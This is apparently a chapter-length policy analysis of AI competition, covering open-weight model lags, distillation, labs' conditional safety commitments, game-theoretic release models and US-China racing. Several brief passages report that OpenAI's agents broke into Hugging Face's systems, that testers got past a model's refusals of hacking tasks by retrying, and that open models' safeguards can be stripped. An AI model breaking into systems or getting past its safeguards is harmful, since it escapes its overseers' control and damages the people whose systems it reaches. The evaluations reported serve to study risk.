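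Sam Altman called R1 impressive and promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had already said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January. The clearer changes were in access, as OpenAI let free users try o3-mini and soon showed more of the model's reasoning. In August it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. These models posed little threat to OpenAI's lead. The larger one scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while Alibaba's best open model already scored 146 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, scored 150.

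Meta had been the main American advocate of open weights. After R1's release, Mark Zuckerberg said that the world would adopt one open-source standard and that it should be American. But Meta's next open models, Llama 4, disappointed many developers, and in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark without the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Several agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, but in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models, as DeepSeek had.

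### Faster research or louder competition?

Share prices, speeches and bans show that people felt more competition, but not that researchers made discoveries sooner. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis even claim, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely too strong, since many companies offered R1 to customers, but it is a useful warning against treating attention as progress.

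There is good evidence that R1 helped followers. Its method gave academics and small companies a tested recipe for training reasoning models, and its outputs gave them training data. The evidence that it helped the leaders is weaker. OpenAI already had o1 and had announced the stronger o3 a month before R1 came out. Leading laboratories can also copy ideas from open models and have more computing power to exploit those ideas, but they rarely reveal which ones they use.

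R1's history shows that a follower can catch up quickly without any openness from the leader. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on unusual machine-learning problems, finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first capable open reasoning model, R1, arrived four months after o1-preview. OpenAI had not published the weights of GPT-4 or o1-preview. Once it had shown that training models to reason worked, other laboratories knew where to put their effort. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months using limited public information.

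### Training on a rival's outputs

A company can also learn from a closed model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. A laboratory that sells access to its model can't completely prevent this, because customers have to see the answers.

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs in this way. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but said the web pages they trained on might have included text from other companies' models. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on answers from Claude. That November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities taken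 from American models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the models' answers.

Distillation probably saves a lot of computing power, but not enough to explain all of China's progress. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to another model, and that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion from Claude. It guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can make training several times more efficient. But in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distilled models may also do better on standard tests than in ordinary use. A company that wants strong reasoning usually still has to do its own large-scale training by trial and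 error.

The US government has not settled on a response. By mid-October 2026 it had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Under one bill, Congress would ask the government's standards agency to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026). A definition matters because businesses and researchers routinely train small models on the outputs of larger ones, sometimes with permission.

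Laboratories are protecting themselves by sharing less. Anthropic has made it harder for users to extract Claude's reasoning. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading laboratories refuse to publish even old models partly because they fear distillation. A laboratory could go further and offer its best model only to selected customers. That would protect its lead, but outsiders would know less about what the model can do.

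### How far behind open models are in 2026

The leading Chinese open models in 2026 include Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 series and Alibaba's Qwen models. Estimates of how far they lag depend on the test and the period.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
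| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 in October 2026 | 6–7 months |

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. One of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

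Kimi K3 attracted the most attention. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced K3, which rivalled the best American models on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the announcement revived most of the policy arguments that had followed R1. K3's test results are consistent with Amodei's estimate, because a model can be close on general tests and further behind on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag in cyber capabilities in October that falls within his range.

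### What a lag measures

Researchers calculate how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open model on a given day and finding the last date when the best closed model was no better. For example, on 28 May 2026 the best open model in Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so by this simple method the open model was at least six months behind.

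Epoch AI reports a lower headline figure because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. It resamples the test results many times and treats the open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. This gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, compared with six if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

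The measured lag also depends on the date chosen. By the simple method, Kimi K2.6 was only about five months behind when Moonshot released it on 20 April. By 28 May the lag had grown by more than a month because no better open model had come out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures each model only on its release date, and puts GLM-5.2 just 3.4 months behind.

Most of these figures probably understate the gap. Companies can tune their models to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that these tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models to themselves. The figures could overstate the gap if researchers test an open model through a hosting company that runs it badly.

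Even a perfect estimate of the lag between open and closed models wouldn't show whether openness speeds up development. If both improve by 2 points a month and the gap is 8 points, the lag is four months. If both improve by 4 points a month and the gap is 16 points, the lag is still four months, even though both are improving twice as fast.

A lag can also shrink for several reasons. Followers might be copying more, leaders might be slowing down, or a government might have given the followers more money. And most of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which have less computing power, partly because of American export controls. Their lag therefore reflects their resources as well as their decision to publish. We would learn more from a case in which someone restricted access to some research but not to equally promising research.

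### Evidence from genes and mice

Genetics provides two such cases. Around 2000, the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing the human genome. The public project released its data freely. When Celera sequenced a gene first, companies had to pay to use its data commercially, and academics couldn't pass the data on. These restrictions ended once the public project had sequenced the same gene, which happened within about two years.

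In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared later work on the two groups of genes and found that Celera's restrictions reduced scientific research and product development, such as new genetic tests, by about 20 to 30 percent. The difference persisted for years after the data became free. Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams also compared research on the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and again found that the restrictions had held research back.

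Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied mice that scientists had genetically engineered for research. The chemical company DuPont held patents on two ways of making them and restricted how academics could share the mice. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that removed most of these restrictions for academics. The affected mice then attracted more new researchers than other engineered mice did, and these researchers took the work in more varied directions. The number of new kinds of mice that scientists created didn't fall, which suggests that openness hadn't weakened their incentive to create them.

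These studies are good evidence for Bostrom's view that sharing speeds up research by outsiders. They also suggest that a short period of secrecy can have a lasting effect. But the 20 to 30 percent is a difference between groups of genes, so total research fell by less if some researchers moved from Celera's genes to free ones. A later study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on genes had little effect on further research, so the terms of access seem to matter more than ownership.

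The results carry over best to people who build on existing AI models. An academic can do useful work with free weights, much as a geneticist with an ordinary laboratory could with a free sequence. But that academic still can't train the next frontier model, even with access to weights and papers, because training it costs billions. Some companies can get further by starting from someone else's model. Anysphere, for instance, built the main model in its programming tool Cursor on one from Moonshot. Chatham House, the British policy institute, suggests that a shift towards cheap open models could help more countries compete, though mostly in using AI rather than in leading its development.

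### What free models do to the reward

Open weights also affect how much a laboratory gains by winning. Many companies can host the same open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing power. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Customers who don't need the best model have little reason to pay the higher price.

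Free open-weight models should lower the winner's reward, which in Gan's model would make laboratories race less. But a free model can hurt the laboratory in second place even more. Suppose the leader earns 100 and a laboratory six months behind earns 40. If a free model as good as the second laboratory's appears, the leader might earn 80 and the second laboratory only 5. The leader earns less, but the difference between winning and losing has risen from 60 to 75, so both have more reason to hurry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. It depends on how many customers insist on the best model.

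### Safety research and releases that nobody can undo

Supporters of open weights argue that they help safety researchers, many of whom don't work for a leading laboratory. Some safety research requires changing a model or examining its inner workings, which a company's ordinary customers can't do. AISI, which is worried about open models' hacking abilities, uses open weights for some of its safety research. Open weights also let users keep their data private and avoid depending on a developer that might change or withdraw the model.

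The main objection to open weights is that a developer can't take them back. A company that runs a closed model can monitor its users, ban criminals and fix a weakness in its safeguards. With an open model, anyone can remove the safeguards and keep a copy. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

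Defenders can use the same open-weight models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time to prepare with better closed models, but this helps only if hospitals and other likely targets use it.

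Bostrom's objection about short leads is less convincing for today's frontier laboratories. The median lead among them lasts about seven weeks, while the best open models are at least several months behind. A laboratory that pauses for two months will probably lose first place to a closed competitor long before an open model catches up. Open weights would matter more if the leading laboratories slowed down together. They would then have perhaps four to seven months before open models reached their level, or longer if the open developers depend on copying the leaders.

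As a compromise, laboratories could publish models well behind their best, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American laboratories do this regularly, after independent tests, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. Researchers would get weights to study, and the leading laboratories would give up little of their advantage. But customers might still choose a Chinese open model if it were better, and a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous if the frontier has advanced far enough.

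## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A laboratory that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety policies with this problem in mind. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing if a careful project got close to AGI first, and in 2025 reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without them. In 2026, Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. Competition has clearly affected what these companies are willing to promise, but it is much harder to tell whether it has reduced their safety work, because they publish so little about that work.

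### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

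In the Armstrong model, the leader could be safer if its nearest rival dropped out. Suppose every laboratory's capability is public, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.05 ahead of OpenAI and 0.2 ahead of a third laboratory. The leader's safety is then only 0.1. If OpenAI drops out, the third laboratory becomes the nearest rival, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.4.

But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to AGI and has the right values. Its founders started the company because they didn't trust the leader at the time, so they might not easily trust the next one. When several laboratories are about equally advanced, each may also believe it will be first. OpenAI argued in the same charter that it had to stay at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone wouldn't give it enough influence.

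Not For Private Gain, a group that criticized OpenAI's restructuring as a business, concluded in its *November update* that the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter survived the change. But in April 2026, Sam Altman published new principles that didn't include it. *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a complete reversal on competition, and *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) notes that mentions of AGI fell from 12 to two. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it isn't clear whether the promise stands.

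### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explains the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

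There is a reasonable argument for such a clause, but it applies only to misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's system to plan an attack, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still inconvenience honest customers. If the danger is instead that developers lose control of an AI system, a rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own system any safer.

Critics soon objected to the clause, Fortune (2025) reported in an article that cites Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. A single careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry. If every laboratory had the same clause and kept its safeguards only slightly stronger than its weakest rival's, the least careful developer would in effect set everyone's standard. Laboratories might also have grounds to invoke the clause often, because open-weight models match closed ones within months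 and anyone can remove the open models' safeguards. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify whether developers of open-weight models count as frontier developers.

OpenAI has since published a second framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Laws have an advantage over voluntary policies because they still bind a company when its competitors break them.

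### Anthropic gives up its unconditional pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that overall risk depends on every developer, and that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense "if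 competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. By itself, it plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and set public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It also makes three promises that depend on competitors:

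| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
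| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Because the table has no row for a close race with at least one careless rival, Anthropic's promise to delay is weakest in that case, when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic has had trouble defining. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to double. But Anthropic uses a different baseline and also requires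 signs that progress will speed up further.

### What critics made of the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old promise in practice, but argues that people had relied on that promise and that dropping it makes later agreements between laboratories and governments harder. In a second article, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic, even while ahead, doesn't follow its own industry-wide recommendations.

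Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and ambitious goals work better. He has a point, because a company that expects to break a rigid promise may define its danger thresholds so that it never reaches them. But outsiders can check a specific promise, while only the company knows how hard it tried to reach a goal.

Anthropic softened the policy's wording in April. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had always been free to pause in other circumstances, and the July version adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company planned in October to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's stock market filing that month as ruling out slowing down alone, but in November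 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company can do more than it has promised, but its rivals can't count on it doing so.

### Can conditional promises slow a race?

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety: it trusts others to cooperate, everyone gains more from cooperating, it loses less if others don't reciprocate, it gains less by exploiting others' caution, and it expects to do worse if nobody cooperates.

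An escape clause like OpenAI's can reduce what a company loses when others don't reciprocate. In the coordination problem described earlier, a team that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 0, so it holds back only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one third. If a clause lets the team drop its precautions once it sees the rival racing, and this raises its payoff to 0.5, the threshold falls to one fifth. The clause may also discourage the rival from racing, because the rival's advantage won't last as long.

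This argument assumes that laboratories start out careful and relax only if another does. But Anthropic's second promise takes effect only after every relevant competitor has become careful. If two laboratories made this promise to each other, both could stay careless indefinitely without breaking it.

Promises of this kind also weaken as the number of laboratories grows. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all four did would be about 41 percent. A new laboratory can therefore release the others from their promises even if it never takes the lead.

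Conditional promises also require good information about rivals. A laboratory that wrongly believes a rival has neglected safety may relax its own safeguards, and the rival may then do the same. Laboratories could avoid some of these mistakes by testing each other's models and sharing safety information, but Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of American antitrust law may deter them. Competition authorities have good reason to distrust agreements between rivals, since companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or keep newcomers out.

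### How much laboratories invest in safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI much smarter than people, over four years. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

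Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the promised amount would soon have been a small share of its computing power. If that power tripled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 total would be about 2 percent of the 2025 total.

Testing time seems to have fallen too. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI published its revised framework shortly afterwards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, though people still did some of the testing, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

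Faster testing isn't necessarily worse. A program can run tests in hours that would take a person weeks, and the structural genomics groups worked faster than other laboratories without producing worse protein structures. But automated tests mostly look for problems people have already thought of, while people given more time may find new ones.

Anthropic has published a more direct measure. In a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6 percent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and 12 percent of the part used by AI systems doing research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft of its stock market filing, Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending and warned that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers.

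Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. If safety received 6 percent of that throughout the six months, it cost about $360 million, or 2 percent of revenue. That would be about 4 percent of all the company's computing power, close to the 5 percent that Gan assumes in his model.

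This estimate could easily be wrong. It relies on one week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety, which is not always clear. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A filter that blocks dangerous requests runs while customers are using the model, so the computing power it uses may not count as research.

Staff numbers have similar problems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. That is a substantial change for a company of about 5,300 people, but we don't know how many were already doing such work.

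We cannot conclude from any of these figures that competition reduced safety investment. We would need comparable figures from several laboratories over several years, with some laboratories facing less competition than others. Even rising safety investment might not be enough if systems improve faster than safeguards, as can happen in Jensen and colleagues' model.

### How competition can reward safety

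Competition can also encourage companies to be careful. Askell and colleagues point to pressure from customers, courts and regulators. Investors may also punish mistakes, as they did after Bard's error. They don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after it announced its delay in November, although one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

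These pressures are weaker when a danger is hidden or could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks neither safety laws nor liability is enough alone, so he wants new laws to leave existing liability in place, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Recruitment is central to what Amodei calls the "race to the top". In this view, a careful laboratory shows that good practices are possible, and its rivals then copy them to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits did this, he writes, the other companies almost always became more interested in those practices.

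Mowshowitz likes this idea but doubts some of the evidence. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say what they think the company wants to hear, which could give other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits. Amodei also has an interest in the conclusion his account supports.

Safety policies are a better example because other companies visibly adopted them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks after Anthropic did, and California and New York later made some of the same practices law. Anthropic probably influenced them, but the British government had also asked laboratories to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so competition for staff wasn't the only cause.

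Amodei admits that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy has a drawback. Anthropic can influence its rivals more if it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a laboratory can set an example from second place, and Amodei partly accepts this. They disagree mostly about how safe Anthropic's practices are. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small if they work carefully, so it is worth accepting some acceleration to spread good practices. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate, so spreading them does not justify the acceleration.

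### When companies release too early and when they wait

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model how competition affects when companies release AI systems. Two companies each have a system that might be unsafe. Each can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and the company can then withdraw an unsafe one. The first company to release a safe system keeps more than half the market when the other enters. This might happen because the leader learns from its users, because its own AI helps it build the next version, or because customers find it hard to switch.

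This example uses their assumptions with invented numbers. A safe system earns 100 in each of two periods if one company has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its owner 500. Two companies that sell at the same time split these gains and losses equally. Each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, but the two systems are similar, so the chance that both are safe is 72 percent. Testing for one period finds any fault.

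Each company can expect 44 if both wait but 34 if both release now, because releasing now risks having to pay for an unsafe system. Whether a company waits then depends on how much of the market the first company to release keeps.

| First company's later share | If the rival waits: wait or release | If the rival releases: wait or release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 or 31 | 37 or 34 | Both wait |
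| 70% | 44 or 38 | 30 or 34 | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | 44 or 46 | 22 or 34 | Both release |

The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma when the share is 80 percent, but they have a coordination problem when it is 70 percent. In the coordination problem, each releases early only because it fears the other will, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. In the example, a company should wait if it thinks there is more than a 44 percent chance that its rival will wait too.

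This kind of race is more likely when companies build similar systems. If one company's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so a company that waits will probably have to share the market with an established rival. Laboratories that copy each other's methods or build on the same open model may have more reason to hurry, and their systems may also share more faults.

Similarity has the opposite effect when private testing is poor. If the two systems are identical and testing reveals nothing, the companies can learn whether the systems are safe only if one of them releases. Suppose the first company to release keeps 60 percent of the market. A company that releases alone can expect to gain 28, while its rival can expect 32 by waiting and joining later if all goes well, so each would rather the other went first. If the chance of a fault is 25 percent instead of 20, a company that goes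 first expects to lose 5, so neither releases, although together they could expect to gain 25 if both did.

Google's long wait before ChatGPT and its hurry afterwards look a little like this model. But the sudden rise in the expected reward could explain the hurry even if Google had learned nothing new about safety.

Choi and colleagues call the second problem "insufficient entry" because the companies would earn more in total if they released earlier. But when a fault would do enough harm, society is usually better off if both companies wait.

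Making companies pay for the harm they cause helps, but doesn't solve the first problem. Suppose an unsafe system does 2,000 of harm, and a safe one earns the company 100 in profit and is worth another 300 to consumers. The company gets a quarter of the total benefit, so under Choi and colleagues' formula, it pays a quarter of the harm, which is 500, the amount in the example. A single company would then wait, which is the best timing for society. Two companies would still release early if the first to release could keep 80 percent of the market.

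They suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and encouraging companies to build less similar systems, but doubt that governments can do much about either. When fear of missing out drives a race, they think direct rules based on risk, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, may be necessary. The first-mover advantage among today's laboratories may be small, since customers switch easily and the lead changes often. That advantage could grow if AI assistants learn so much about their users that switching becomes a nuisance, or if the leading laboratory's models help it pull further ahead.

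If a company can withdraw an unsafe system, as assumed here, an early release is a useful experiment that does limited harm if it goes wrong. But a company can't withdraw open weights, and nobody could undo a catastrophe. In those cases, the company would learn about the danger too late to avoid the damage, so the case for testing before release is much stronger.

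## Competition between the United States and China

No authority can fine the United States or China for carelessness, so if the two countries race to build advanced AI, each one's caution depends largely on what it thinks the other is doing. Their companies compete, but the two governments may not be racing toward the same goal.

### What each country wants

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, aims for 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) the ultimate goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China's government isn't obviously trying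 to build superintelligence first, at least in public, but a secret programme might not be visible from outside.

American officials talk about winning much more openly. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, referring to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has also let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, which *Triple Risk* cites as a sign that the administration isn't consistently racing. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so selling the chips could also be a way of competing.

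If China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, it would lose little by reaching AGI second, as long as it could still buy or copy the technology. It would lose much more if it expected the United States to use AGI against it.

### How fear of a rival can start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talking about an AI race could help create one. Officials who hear that a rival is racing have a reason to hurry, and the rival may take their hurry as proof of hostile plans. Such talk also makes it harder for countries to cooperate on safety.

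*Triple Risk* cites later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organizations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour speed. That interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't prove them wrong, since Americans might also be the first to talk about a Chinese threat if it were real.

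The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. Germany never came close to a bomb, and Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the project if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly losing the war.

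The missile race of the 1950s also continued after the belief that drove it proved false. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The United States hurried to catch up instead. It learned in 1961 that it was far ahead, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000 missiles. Correcting a false belief about a rival may therefore not be enough to stop a race once governments have committed money and staff to it.

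### When a lagging state gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can use a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level each period. It can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, a weaker version it understands better (unless it is at level 1), or nothing.

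A state that tries to use the technology can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two states. In a disaster, both states receive −1.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Each has a 25 percent chance of moving up in each period, and the leader's weaker version causes a disaster 5 percent of the time. The table shows what happens as the most powerful versions become more dangerous. The strategies come from the paper, and the last column follows from its rules.

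| Danger of using the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Both use their most powerful versions immediately | 16% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 25% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |

Safety researchers who cut the powerful version's danger from 25 to 15 percent would therefore make a disaster four times as likely. At 25 percent, both states think it is too risky to use, but at 15 percent, each thinks it is worth the risk and expects its rival to use it too. Economists call this risk compensation. Once both states are using the powerful version, cutting its danger further, from 15 to 10 percent, lowers the overall risk of disaster from 16 to 11 percent.

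Making a powerful technology safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk between bitter rivals, because they use it even when it is very dangerous. Friendlier states are more likely to cancel out a small safety improvement by taking more risks.

The effect of a close race also depends on enmity. In the last row of the table, the chance of disaster rises from 4 to 9 percent if the laggard catches up, because nobody takes any risk until then. When enmity is high, catching up can lower the chance of disaster.

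Suppose that enmity is 0.95, progress is slow, and each attempt by the laggard has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard waits, its rival will probably win, and the laggard's expected loss is about 0.93. When one of the laggard's own attempts decides the race, its average loss is 11/14, or 0.79. It therefore keeps trying, and the race ends in disaster 41 percent of the time. If it catches up, it can use a weaker version with only a 1 percent chance of disaster per attempt, and the overall risk of disaster falls to 7 percent.

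A competitor that is behind and has almost no chance of winning gives up, which is often the safest outcome. The most dangerous rival is one that is behind, hates to lose, and still has some hope of winning. China might fit this description if its leaders saw an American victory as almost as bad as a catastrophe, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say how close they are to that view.

Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model as a reason to help or hinder one side. A small change in the gap between the two sides could raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on numbers that nobody knows. Reducing enmity is safer, because in the model it never raises that risk.

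### What states learn about each other

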